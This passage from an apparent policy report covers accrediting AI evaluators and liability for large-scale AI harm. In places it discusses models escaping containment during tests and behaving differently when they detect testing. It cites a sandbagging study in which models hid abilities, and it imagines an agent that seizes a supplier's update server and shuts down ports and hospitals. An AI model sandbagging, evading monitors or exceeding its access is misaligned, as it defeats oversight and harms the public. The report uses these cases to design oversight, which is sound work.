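An assessor could check containment directly. Before a test begins, the evaluator would run a harmless program that tries to reach the internet and confirm that it fails. During the test, someone independent of the testing team would monitor the traffic and have the power to cut the connection. The developer and evaluator would agree in writing who is responsible for each barrier, because each could otherwise assume that the other was handling it. The evaluator itself would have to report any escape to the national authority, even if its client preferred to investigate first, and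 carry enough insurance to cover claims for negligent work.

A model tested in a sealed environment may behave differently than it would with real websites and customers, and may even detect that it is being tested. An evaluator can reduce the difference by building realistic copies of outside systems. This is expensive, but seems justified for a model with strong hacking skills.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

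A developer unhappy with its evaluator can usually hire another the next year. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Each year, industrial plants in Gujarat, India, had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the regulator on 473 plants. About half stayed under the old rules. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other technicians to repeat a sample of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

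Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). The repeat measurements showed that 59% actually did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules and were more honest under the new ones, so a lack of skill cannot explain most of the false reports.

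Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest effect, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. This is unusually strong evidence for an audit reform because it covers companies' behaviour as well as auditors' reports.

The experiment can't fully separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements, because the researchers introduced them together. Pollution is also easier to measure than the safety of an AI model. A technician can check an auditor's reading by putting a probe in the chimney, whereas two honest AI evaluators may disagree about how hard to test a model. Random assignment would also matter less in AI, where there are perhaps a dozen developers and a handful of qualified evaluators, who all know each other.

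Paying evaluators centrally and repeating some of their tests would transfer better. An authority could charge developers a levy, pay evaluators from it and repeat a fifth of their tests, chosen at random. An evaluator that softened one result a year would have an 80% chance of escaping notice each year. Its chance of escaping notice for five years in a row would be 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%. The risk of being caught might be enough to deter evaluators if the penalty was losing accreditation.

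Financial auditing is the main counterexample, because companies still choose and pay their auditors. But legislators had to add other protections after failures. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year, and in 2002 Congress created a public board to inspect audit firms and barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. AI evaluation currently has neither protection.

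### Three laws in two states

California and Illinois passed the first American laws on auditing AI companies in 2026. None of them follows the Gujarat model.

| | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key date | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 | Annual audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Who approves the evaluator? | A state agency designates applicants | The same agency registers them | Nobody |
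| Who chooses and pays? | The company | The company | The developer |
| Does the law require an audit? | No | No | Yes, for large frontier developers |
| Who receives the audit report? | The law doesn't say | The company | The developer, which publishes a redacted copy |
| What does a bad finding trigger? | Nothing automatic | Nothing automatic | Nothing automatic, though the state can use it as evidence |

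SB 813 comes closest to accreditation. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires California's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess an AI system's risks, has enough technical experts and is free of the assessed company's control. An organisation may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, but not if the payment depends on the result.

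The agency must also set out procedures for suspending or ending a designation. Possible grounds include false statements in audit reports, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity. The law has no specific rule on containing a model during a test. Each designated organisation will report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and relevant changes to its funding. The agency must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, which brings in expertise and also gives those companies a say in the criteria for the evaluators they will hire.

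No company has to hire one of these organisations, so Senator Jerry McNerney's office seems right to call the law a voluntary framework. An early version of the bill offered a much stronger incentive. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that courts would have presumed a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model. Under the final law, an audit is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit. Dropping the presumption was probably wise, because it would have given developers a reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

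*AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) creates a compulsory register for people who audit whether a company's AI controls comply with state law. Auditors must list the standards they use and any accreditation they hold, but they don't have to pass an examination, and the state must announce that registration is not an endorsement. Auditors can therefore register by filing paperwork, and the state learns about their competence mostly through complaints.

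The independence rules in AB 1405 are more demanding. Auditors may not check their own work, have business ties that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, or seek a job with the company they are auditing during the audit. They also can't assign anyone to the audit who held a relevant job at the company in the past 12 months. An earlier version would have barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final law leaves this out, so an auditor could issue a favourable report and then immediately seek a job there.

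Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the audited company and does not have to send a copy to the state. The report must at least state the audit's limitations, such as evidence the auditor could not see. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules on reports and independence instead of some of the law's requirements. This will help large accountancy firms enter the market, although their expertise is in company controls rather than in the harm a model could do, for example to a hospital network.

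Only Illinois requires independent audits. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting experts in frontier safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the findings. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the California and New York regimes, which Illinois mostly followed, have no such requirement.

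The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer complied with the section of the law on frameworks, transparency reports and summaries of internal risks, and examines the developer's internal controls. As under California's SB 53, a weak framework is enough if the developer follows it. The developer must give the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs, but can require the auditor to read them on site and forbid copying or note-taking. A ban on notes would make it difficult for the auditor to write a detailed report or defend it later.

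Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and Attorney General. Officials can request access to the report, but the developer may still redact it. This is odd because the law also exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public records requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to see some. A treaty should give the national authority the full text and allow redactions only in the public version.

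The Attorney General can sue a developer that skips the audit, for up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. A critical audit could be damaging evidence against a developer, because breaking its own framework carries the same penalties. The audit does not itself stop a release or require the developer to fix anything.

The emergency agency already charges large developers their share of the cost of administering the law. To support independent payment, legislators could add auditors' fees to that charge and let the agency assign the auditors. This would make Illinois's system much more like Gujarat's.

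More laws of this kind seem likely. MLex (2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, who expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers have promised evaluators access that no American law requires. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company and give them access like an employee's, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could watch training, question staff and trace a problem to the decision that caused it.

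Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving this access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should have expertise and be independent, which includes not holding shares in the company they examine.

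Accenture's case shows how hard it is to define an evaluator's independence. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and that the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture takes in about $70 billion a year, so it hardly needs Anthropic's evaluation fees, and it has more staff than any nonprofit evaluator. But it also earns money by helping clients use Anthropic's models, and a harsh report could hurt that business. AB 1405's rule on business relationships might exclude such a firm, while the Illinois rule might not, since it covers only a financial interest in the other party.

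Some nonprofits would use their own funds for pilot projects with Anthropic, which makes them less dependent on the developer. But they then need donors, many of whom made their money in technology. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said in CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluators need a "viable business model". A levy would give evaluators such a model.

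OpenAI followed on 16 November, signing agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements provide less access than Altman had promised. OpenAI presents the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, but those commitments are weaker than Altman's promise, and outsiders cannot force OpenAI to provide the additional access.

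Access also depends on whether staff feel free to talk. CNBC reported in October that OpenAI had fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, employees who don't know what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less. The Illinois law would not settle this, because it protects safety staff who report serious dangers or violations to the state, federal authorities or certain colleagues, but not those who report them to an outside auditor.

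Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests organising the work around the developer's own safety claims. If a developer claims that its monitoring would catch an agent copying the weights, the evaluator tries to show that it would not, then publishes the result. This gives the evaluator something definite to check. A developer could still avoid the most awkward questions by making no claims about them, so the national authority should decide which claims a developer has to make. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings don't influence decisions, and under the 2026 pledges the developer decides how much influence they have.

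### Laboratories that have to keep passing

The OPCW checks competence much more strictly. It has its own laboratory but sends samples from an investigation to independent laboratories, often run by governments. To qualify, a laboratory needs accreditation and good marks in three consecutive proficiency tests, including the top grade in at least two.

In a proficiency test, the laboratory receives samples that may contain tiny amounts of chemicals relevant to the convention, mixed with harmless ones. It has 15 days to identify them. Reporting a chemical that is not there counts as a failure, so a laboratory can't pass by reporting relevant chemicals in every sample. Laboratories must take a test every year, and the OPCW suspends those whose results worsen. About two dozen are currently designated for environmental samples.

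When the OPCW sends samples off-site for analysis, at least two designated laboratories must analyse them. If each laboratory would miss a nerve agent one time in ten, and their errors were independent, both would miss it only one time in a hundred. Two AI evaluators that used the same public tests would give much less reassurance, because a model that wrongly passed one evaluation would probably pass the other.

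AI evaluation has no official equivalent of proficiency testing, but researchers have built something close. The exercise by Marks and colleagues was in effect a proficiency test with one sample. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues (2025), came closer still. One team, mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute, trained five models, some of which hid their abilities. Another team could not reliably identify which ones were underperforming on purpose. Further training usually restored a hidden ability, but it sometimes produced false alarms by improving the honest models too.

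A public institute could test evaluators regularly. It would train small, harmless models, hide an ability in some of them, and send them to evaluators without saying which. An evaluator would lose marks both for missing a hidden ability and for reporting one that was not there. Many evaluators might fail at the moment, and governments ought to know that before they rely on a report that finds nothing wrong.

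### What a clean report can prove

Scholefield and colleagues quote a 2024 statement by the UK institute that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. The institute is not known to have withdrawn the statement, and the study of hidden abilities, which its researchers helped write a year later, supports it.

Some of the difficulty is ordinary statistics. If a tester runs a model many times and never sees a dangerous action, the true rate could still be as high as:

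upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ number of runs

If a model completes a number of test runs without misbehaving, the upper limit on its failure rate is roughly three divided by that number, at 95% confidence. After 300 clean runs, the model might still misbehave in up to 1% of cases, so a company that runs a million agent tasks a day could see up to 10,000 dangerous actions daily. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million clean runs. The formula also holds only if the model behaves the same way during tests as afterwards, which isn't the case for a model that recognises tests and acts differently in them.

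An accredited evaluator should report its test results rather than certify that a model is safe. For example, it can report that a named version, with stated tools and budget, failed to break into a simulated network after skilled staff had spent 200 hours trying to help it. The licensing authority would then decide whether that was enough. Evaluators can be more definite when a model succeeds, because a single break-in proves that the model can do it.

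Narrow accreditation that names the tests it covers and states their limits seems better than none, because without it developers would still publish favourable reports from evaluators they chose themselves. Some critics conclude that accreditation would do harm by giving weak tests official approval. This is a real danger, especially if courts or customers take "accredited" to mean "safe".

### Public or private evaluators

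A public institute can see classified information about weapons, so it is the natural choice for testing whether a model could help build a nuclear or biological one. It also doesn't depend on the developer for future contracts. But a government that also promotes its AI industry may be reluctant to publish findings that hurt a national champion.

Private evaluators can grow faster, try more varied methods, and criticise governments as well as developers. Their weakness is that they depend on clients or donors, and some also sell products. Apollo, for instance, offers monitoring software called Watcher. If it became an auditor under a rule like AB 1405's, it could not assess monitoring controls that it had largely designed for a developer.

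A public institute could reasonably run the most sensitive tests, set the proficiency examinations and repeat a sample of private results, while private evaluators do most of the other work. An independent accreditation body would have to assess the public institute's testing too, because state-run tests can also be inaccurate. The FRONTIER Act proposes licensing evaluators but not developers, which would cover part of this arrangement. But an authority that can punish only evaluators has little power over a developer that ignores an unfavorable report.

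### Recognising another country's results

Unless states recognize each other's accredited evaluators, a developer that releases a model in 30 countries might face 30 versions of the same test. Each evaluator would also need access to the model, which would create 30 opportunities for a leak. Most countries don't have qualified evaluators.

Since 2001, laboratory accreditors have run an arrangement that lets them avoid repeating one another's assessments. Teams from several countries examine each accreditation body, and the members then treat one another's accreditations as equivalent. Governments are usually free to ignore the arrangement. But under EU law, each member state names a single national accreditation body, and authorities in the other states must accept the certificates of any such body that has passed peer review. An AI treaty could include a similar duty, perhaps with an exception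 for national security.

When many countries rely on one evaluator's approval, its failure can affect all of them. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants across Europe with approval from a German certifier, TÜV Rheinland, which had audited the company's quality system. PIP secretly filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid the evidence before the auditors' announced visits. By the time French inspectors stopped the sales in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants. The EU later required unannounced visits. Accredited AI evaluators should likewise be able to take their own copy of a model, without notice, from the servers that customers or staff are using.

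AI test results also go out of date when a developer changes the model, for example by giving it new tools. Each result should name the exact version and test conditions, and other countries should stop relying on it after a significant change. Minor differences in testers' methods can change results too, as American, British and Singaporean experts found in a joint trial on Meta's Llama 3.1 in November 2024.

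In a text published by the Government of the Netherlands, the Paris signatories commit to publishing their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and creating a public repository of tests and results. The text also says that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, can help make results more comparable. It does not oblige anyone to accept results from another country.

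Like California's SB 53, the Illinois law can accept compliance with designated federal rules in place of its own, but Illinois does so only if the federal rules require independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's. A State party could similarly accept results from another country's evaluators only while they pass shared proficiency tests and send serious findings straight to the authorities.

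## Liability for large-scale harm

Since nobody can yet certify a model as safe, even a careful authority will sometimes license one that later does serious damage. Liability law then decides who pays the victims. It also gives developers a reason to prevent harms the rules don't cover. Suppose a licence requires tests for cyberattacks and help with pathogens, and an engineer notices that the model sometimes sends dangerous instructions to software that balances a power grid. No licence condition covers power grids, so the company could ignore the problem without breaking a rule, but it would have a reason to fix the model if it were liable for a blackout.

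### Who has to prove what

Under fault liability, the victims of a blackout would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the damage. They would need to know which tests the developer ran, which tests a careful company would have run, and whether those tests would have found the problem. Most of that evidence is in the developer's records.

Under strict liability, the developer pays even if it was careful, so victims have to prove only that the model caused their loss. Strict liability also gives developers a reason to release fewer hazardous models, because each release adds to the damages they can expect to pay. Under a fault rule, a developer that always takes reasonable care pays nothing, however many hazardous models it releases. Both rules depend on good logs, because neither helps victims who can't trace the damage to a particular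 model.

A government may also have to pay for harm. If the claim is that it breached its duty of due diligence, the state bringing the claim must prove the breach. The Space Liability Convention of 1972 is much stricter. A state that launches a space object, or whose territory is used for the launch, must pay for any damage the object does on the ground, even if a private company launched it and nobody was careless.

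| | What the claimant must prove | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Fault liability | Carelessness, causation and damage | The company |
| Strict liability | Causation and damage | The company |
| State's breach of due diligence | Poor supervision, causation and damage | The state |
| Space Liability Convention (damage on the ground) | Causation and damage | The launching state |

Canada made the best-known claim under the space convention after Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, crashed in the north of the country in 1978. It sought about C$6 million for the clean-up, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million. The convention does not cap liability, but victims normally depend on their government to bring the claim.

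A similar rule for AI would give governments a very strong reason to supervise developers, and would make American taxpayers pay for harm caused by OpenAI. Governments could recover some of the money by requiring developers to carry insurance, as the US does with launch companies. But a state knows about each launch in advance, whereas an AI agent may take millions of actions a day, so few governments that host frontier developers would be likely to accept unlimited liability.

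### When the damage exceeds the company

A company can't pay more than it has. If it has assets A and runs a yearly probability p of causing a loss L, then:

expected payment = p × min(L, A)

If a company has $10 billion in assets and a 1% chance each year of an accident costing $200 billion, the total expected loss is $2 billion a year. The company's own expected payment is only $100 million a year, because it would be bankrupt after paying the first $10 billion.

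Suppose a safeguard costing $200 million a year would halve the risk. It would prevent $1 billion of expected damage a year but save the company only $50 million, so on these figures the company would not buy it. Switching from fault to strict liability would make it easier for victims to win their case, but it would not increase the amount the company could pay them.

Compulsory insurance changes the company's calculation if the insurer bases the premium on the risk. The simplified figures below assume that the premium equals the insurer's expected payout. The company's yearly cost is that premium plus the risk to its own assets, which it still loses if the damage exceeds the cover.

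| Compulsory cover | Yearly cost at 1% risk | Yearly cost at 0.5% risk | Saving | Worth buying the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million | No |
| $20 billion | $300 million | $150 million | $150 million | No |
| $50 billion | $600 million | $300 million | $300 million | Yes |

The $20 billion row is close to the actual limit of the market. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, found that the largest single liability policies are in the low billions, and that no company seems to have more than $20 billion of cover in total. Ordinary insurance might therefore be too small to make the safeguard worthwhile. Insurance would also fail to do this if the insurer charged the same premium whatever the developer did. Victims would get some money, but the developer would save no more by reducing the risk than it would without insurance.

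An insurer of AI developers would have to inspect them, because no comparable disaster has happened and it could not use past losses to set premiums. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, is optimistic about this because American nuclear insurers employ specialised engineers and regularly inspect plants. Sceptics point to industries where insurers have underpriced risk to win customers or encouraged box-ticking. In his later paper, Trout would try to avoid this with a single specialised insurer, preferably a mutual owned by its policyholders. He would not let a developer meet the insurance requirement through an insurer it owns, because the risk would stay inside the same group. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risk, so he has an interest in the outcome, but the restriction on developer-owned insurers seems necessary under any scheme.

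Among frontier developers, Trout thought that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly pay a $20 billion claim, that many start-ups could not, and that OpenAI, then valued at $300 billion, was an uncertain case. His figures date from mid-2025. A share sale that October valued OpenAI at $500 billion, so it could probably survive such a claim now. However, a valuation isn't cash, and investors might lower it sharply after a disaster.

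Trout now considers limited assets a smaller problem than competition and overconfidence. Insurance could help with overconfidence, because an optimistic founder can dismiss a lawsuit that may never come but has to pay a premium this year. Existing policies won't do this for the worst accidents because, according to Trout, they almost certainly exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure, which would leave many of the cyberattacks that governments fear uncovered.

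### The nuclear conventions

Governments dealt with the same problem when they wanted private companies to build nuclear plants. Most countries that have joined a nuclear liability treaty belong to the Paris Convention of 1960, whose members are mainly in western Europe, or the Vienna Convention of 1963, which is open to countries everywhere. The two conventions share most of their design.

Article 3 of the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Paris Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (2022) makes a nuclear plant's operator strictly liable once a victim proves that a nuclear incident at the plant caused the damage. If an ordinary accident also contributed and nobody can reasonably separate its effects, the operator pays for those too.

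Under Article 6, victims can sue only the operator or, where national law allows it, its insurer, not the company that designed the reactor or supplied a faulty valve. The operator can recover its costs only from an individual who meant to cause nuclear damage, or from a company that agreed to this in a contract. Victims therefore don't have to work out which supplier was at fault, and the suppliers don't each need their own nuclear insurance.

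The operator must carry insurance or other financial security. Its liability may have a cap, but for a normal reactor the cap can't be lower than €700 million per incident. Victims have thirty years to sue over deaths and injuries, and ten years for other damage.

The IAEA's *Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage* includes three principles that matter for accidents across borders. As a rule, only the courts of the country where the incident happened can hear claims, and every other country in the convention must enforce their final judgments. Those courts must also treat foreign victims in the countries covered the same as domestic victims.

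National amounts still vary widely, as these examples from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026) show.

| Country | Power plant operator's liability | Required cover | Further public funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Unlimited | €2.5 billion | Up to €2.5 billion |
| France | €700 million | €700 million | Up to a total of €1.2 billion |
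| Japan | Unlimited | ¥120 billion | As parliament decides |
| Argentina | $80 million | $80 million | Unlimited once the insurance runs out |
| China (2011 figures) | 300 million yuan | 300 million yuan | 800 million yuan or more |

Most members of the Paris Convention also belong to the Brussels Supplementary Convention, which adds public money in two steps. The country where the nuclear plant is located tops up the operator's payment to €1.2 billion, and all the members then together contribute another €300 million.

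The Convention on Supplementary Compensation (CSC), adopted in 1997, was meant to give countries from both systems a common fund. The host country must make available 300 million SDRs (a unit of account based on several currencies), or a little over $400 million. The parties then add public funds, currently about 118 million SDRs, half of which is reserved for victims outside the host country.

The CSC has only 12 parties. To encourage more countries to join, they agreed in January 2026 to stop charging countries without reactors. The UK Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Explanatory Memorandum on an Amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation* (2026) says this would reduce the fund by about £4,000. All 12 parties must ratify even that change before it takes effect. About 90% of contributions to the fund depend on a country's nuclear capacity. An AI fund could use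 a similar formula based on computing capacity.

These treaties have serious gaps. The Soviet Union belonged to none of them when Chernobyl exploded in 1986, and it paid nothing to victims in other countries. China, which has dozens of reactors, still has not joined any of them. Unlimited liability also does not ensure that an operator can pay. After the Fukushima accident, the plant's owner, TEPCO, had to pay more than ¥10 trillion in compensation, over eighty times the ¥120 billion of cover that Japan requires. It could pay only because the government set up a fund to keep it solvent.

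### The American pool

The US raises the money differently. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor owners insure one another by contributing after an accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the amounts as of July 2025.

The owner of each site buys $500 million of private insurance. If damage exceeds that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme pay up to about $158 million per reactor, wherever the accident happened. This produces about $15 billion. A court can add a surcharge of 5%, or $7.9 million per reactor. The total is therefore:

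$500 million + 95 × ($158 million + $7.9 million) ≈ $16.3 billion

If the damage is greater still, Congress has to consider whether to provide more, but it has not promised a particular sum.

The scheme worked well in its one serious test, the 1979 Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania. Insurance staff were ready to help by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. They advanced money for living expenses and asked people to return what they did not use, which some did. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million, including legal costs. This was a small fraction of what the pool could pay, so the accident shows how quickly the scheme can act but gives little evidence of how it would handle a disaster on the scale of Fukushima.

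Sharing liability costs also gives each owner a reason to care about the others' safety. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up an institute that inspects plants and shares good practice. Trout describes a case in which the institute told a company's board about warnings that had been ignored, and the company's two top executives were dismissed as a result.

### A cross-border AI accident

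Suppose governments had agreed on a similar convention for AI. A Polish shipping company rents an agent built on a Californian developer's model to handle customs forms. When a supplier's system blocks the agent, the agent takes over the supplier's update server and sends out code that shuts down ports and hospitals in Poland, Germany and Ukraine. Thirty people die, thousands need treatment, and the total loss is $80 billion.

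A court would first have to decide whether the convention applied. Nuclear damage is fairly easy to define because it comes from radiation. For AI, Trout suggests criteria such as the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, and whether the accident affected critical infrastructure. An accident that closed hospitals and caused $80 billion in losses would surely qualify.

The Vienna Convention offers a model for deciding where victims can sue. It sends claims from some transport accidents outside its members' territory to the courts of the country where the liable operator's plant is. Under a similar rule for AI, claims would go to American courts, which could most easily obtain the logs and seize the developer's assets. That rule would be better than one based on where the incident occurred, which the parties would dispute because it happened partly on the developer's servers, partly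 on the supplier's machine and partly in the ports. Victims abroad would need local offices where they could file claims in their own language.

They would then have to prove that the agent caused their losses, but not that anyone was careless. The money might come from the following sources, in invented amounts based on the nuclear layers.

| Who pays | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's insurer | $5 billion | $5 billion |
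| Ten licensed developers, up to $3 billion each | $30 billion | $35 billion |
| The US government | $15 billion | $50 billion |
| All State parties | $10 billion | $60 billion |

This leaves victims $20 billion short. If the court first pays $1 billion for deaths and injuries, the other claimants share $59 billion against losses of $79 billion, or about 75 cents for each dollar lost. Without the convention, victims might compete in several countries' courts for the assets of one bankrupt company.

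The developers' layer is the least secure. With 95 reactors, any one owner's failure matters little, but ten AI developers might all lose revenue at once if governments withdrew similar models after the accident. The convention should therefore collect part of the $30 billion in advance. The government layer is the hardest politically, because American taxpayers would pay for damage that happened entirely in Europe.

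### Shared control and cheap risk

The Polish company would owe the victims nothing under this scheme, even though it decided what the agent could access. A nuclear operator runs its own plant, whereas a developer, a deployer and a user each control part of what an AI system does. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local company is the obvious defendant, and the model's developer may not know the chatbot exists.

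Channelling claims to the developer makes most sense when an AI agent acts with little human direction, because the deployer then has few ways to prevent an accident. It makes less sense when a deployer removes safeguards or connects a model to hospital equipment against the developer's instructions. A convention could let the developer recover a fixed share of the compensation from a deployer that did this, without making victims wait for that claim to be settled. The convention could also cover only catastrophes and leave ordinary accidents to national law.

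Theft is easier to fit into the nuclear liability model. When nuclear material outside any plant causes damage, the Paris Convention generally holds the last operator that had it liable, and Price-Anderson insurance covers theft and sabotage. An AI developer that remained liable for stolen model weights would have a strong reason to protect them. The same rule would be much harsher on a developer that published its weights, which could face claims over copies that strangers had modified years earlier. Few insurers would cover those claims, so the rule might in practice end the open release of the most capable models.

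The other main objection is to caps on liability. In the earlier example, with a 1% yearly risk of a $200 billion loss, a $60 billion cap would leave $140 billion uncovered. Victims would bear an expected loss of $1.4 billion a year that the developer doesn't pay for, which in effect subsidizes risk-taking. Trout replies that bankruptcy already limits what companies pay, so a cap well above their assets, backed by insurance, is an improvement. He seems right about start-ups, but a low cap would excuse a company like Alphabet from damages it could afford to pay.

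Tran also questions whether governments should use public money to insure private AI companies at all, since their products may not benefit the public in the way vaccines or electricity do. One answer is Trout's proposal that governments act as insurer of last resort and charge premiums based on risk. This would remove much of the subsidy if officials could estimate the risk reasonably well.

### Bhopal and the unratified protocol

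The chemical industry has no worldwide equivalent of the nuclear conventions, and its worst accident shows what victims can face without one. In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked toxic gas that killed thousands of people and injured hundreds of thousands. The American firm Union Carbide held just over half the shares in the Indian company that owned the plant.

India's government took over the victims' claims and sued Union Carbide in New York, arguing that its own courts were not equipped for such a case. The company argued that they were, and in 1986 the American judge agreed and sent the case to India. Three years later, before any trial had established who was responsible, Union Carbide settled for $470 million. India had sought more than $3 billion. Over half a million people received compensation, so the settlement came to roughly $800 each. In 2023 India's Supreme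 Court refused to reopen it.

A single forum would have avoided the first dispute. But channelling liability to the operator might have made things worse if the law had treated the Indian subsidiary as the only operator and protected its richer parent. An AI convention should therefore make the whole corporate group liable. Otherwise, a developer could put its riskiest model in a company with almost no assets.

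European governments have tried to establish a liability treaty for industrial accidents. In 2000 a Romanian gold mine spilled cyanide into rivers that flow into Hungary, and in 2003 members of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted a protocol on accidents that pollute shared waters. It makes operators strictly liable, caps what they owe and requires financial security. It needs 16 ratifications to enter into force. Twenty-four states signed it, but only Hungary appears to have ratified it.

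The nuclear conventions probably did better because the industry wanted them. Companies were reluctant to sell reactors while a single accident could ruin a supplier, and the Paris Convention's preamble states the aim of not hindering nuclear power. Chemical companies were already operating without a treaty and had less to gain. AI developers are also operating without one, although a few very large lawsuits might make a cap on liability more attractive to them.

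### What the law provides now

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive. It would have kept fault liability but made courts presume, in some cases, that a company's carelessness had caused the AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly covers software, including AI. A person injured by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving carelessness, and the directive does not cap the manufacturer's total liability. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

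This would help some victims of the imagined port accident, but far from all of them. Only individuals can claim, so the families of the thirty dead could sue, but the ports and hospitals could not. The directive does not cover purely financial losses or damage to property used only for work. It also does not cover a model that a developer uses internally, because the model has not reached the market, or free open-source software supplied outside a business. Companies can normally argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, which could be a powerful defence for the developer of a frontier model. The directive does not require insurance, so the limited-assets problem remains.

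In the US, victims mostly depend on state law. The California and New York laws on frontier developers let the state seek penalties but give victims no right to sue. Another California law, in force since January 2026, bars a company that developed or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the system acted autonomously. Claimants still have to prove their case.

American courts have so far dealt mostly with harm to individual users. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the app's design to go ahead. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the case. Because it concerned a user, the case is also of little help in predicting how courts would treat strangers harmed by an AI accident. Courts often refuse to compensate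 people for financial loss if they suffered no injury or property damage and had no contract with the defendant, which could exclude much of the $80 billion.

Members of Congress have proposed nearly opposite approaches to AI liability. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in 2025 by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let people sue AI companies under federal product liability rules. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, also introduced in 2025, would protect developers who publish specified information about their models from some lawsuits over tools used by professionals such as doctors. Neither bill is known to have become law.

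### Protection for companies that follow the rules

The RISE Act is an example of a safe harbour, which protects a company from liability if it has met certain requirements. The early version of California's SB 813 was a weaker safe harbour that presumed a certified developer had taken reasonable care.

Supporters argue that companies need to know what the law expects of them. A jury that sees the damage may find almost any precaution inadequate, and a developer that expects to be sued whatever it does has less reason to pay for certification. Detailed safety records can also become evidence against the company that kept them. American aviation law deals with this last problem by letting victims sue airlines but not use the official accident investigators' report as evidence.

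The case against safe harbours is that they remove the main thing liability adds to licensing. In the power grid example, a developer that had passed every required test could ignore the engineer's warning and keep its protection. The danger is greatest where the requirements are weak. California's SB 53 already rewards companies for writing vague frameworks, and immunity for following them would give companies another reason to keep them vague.

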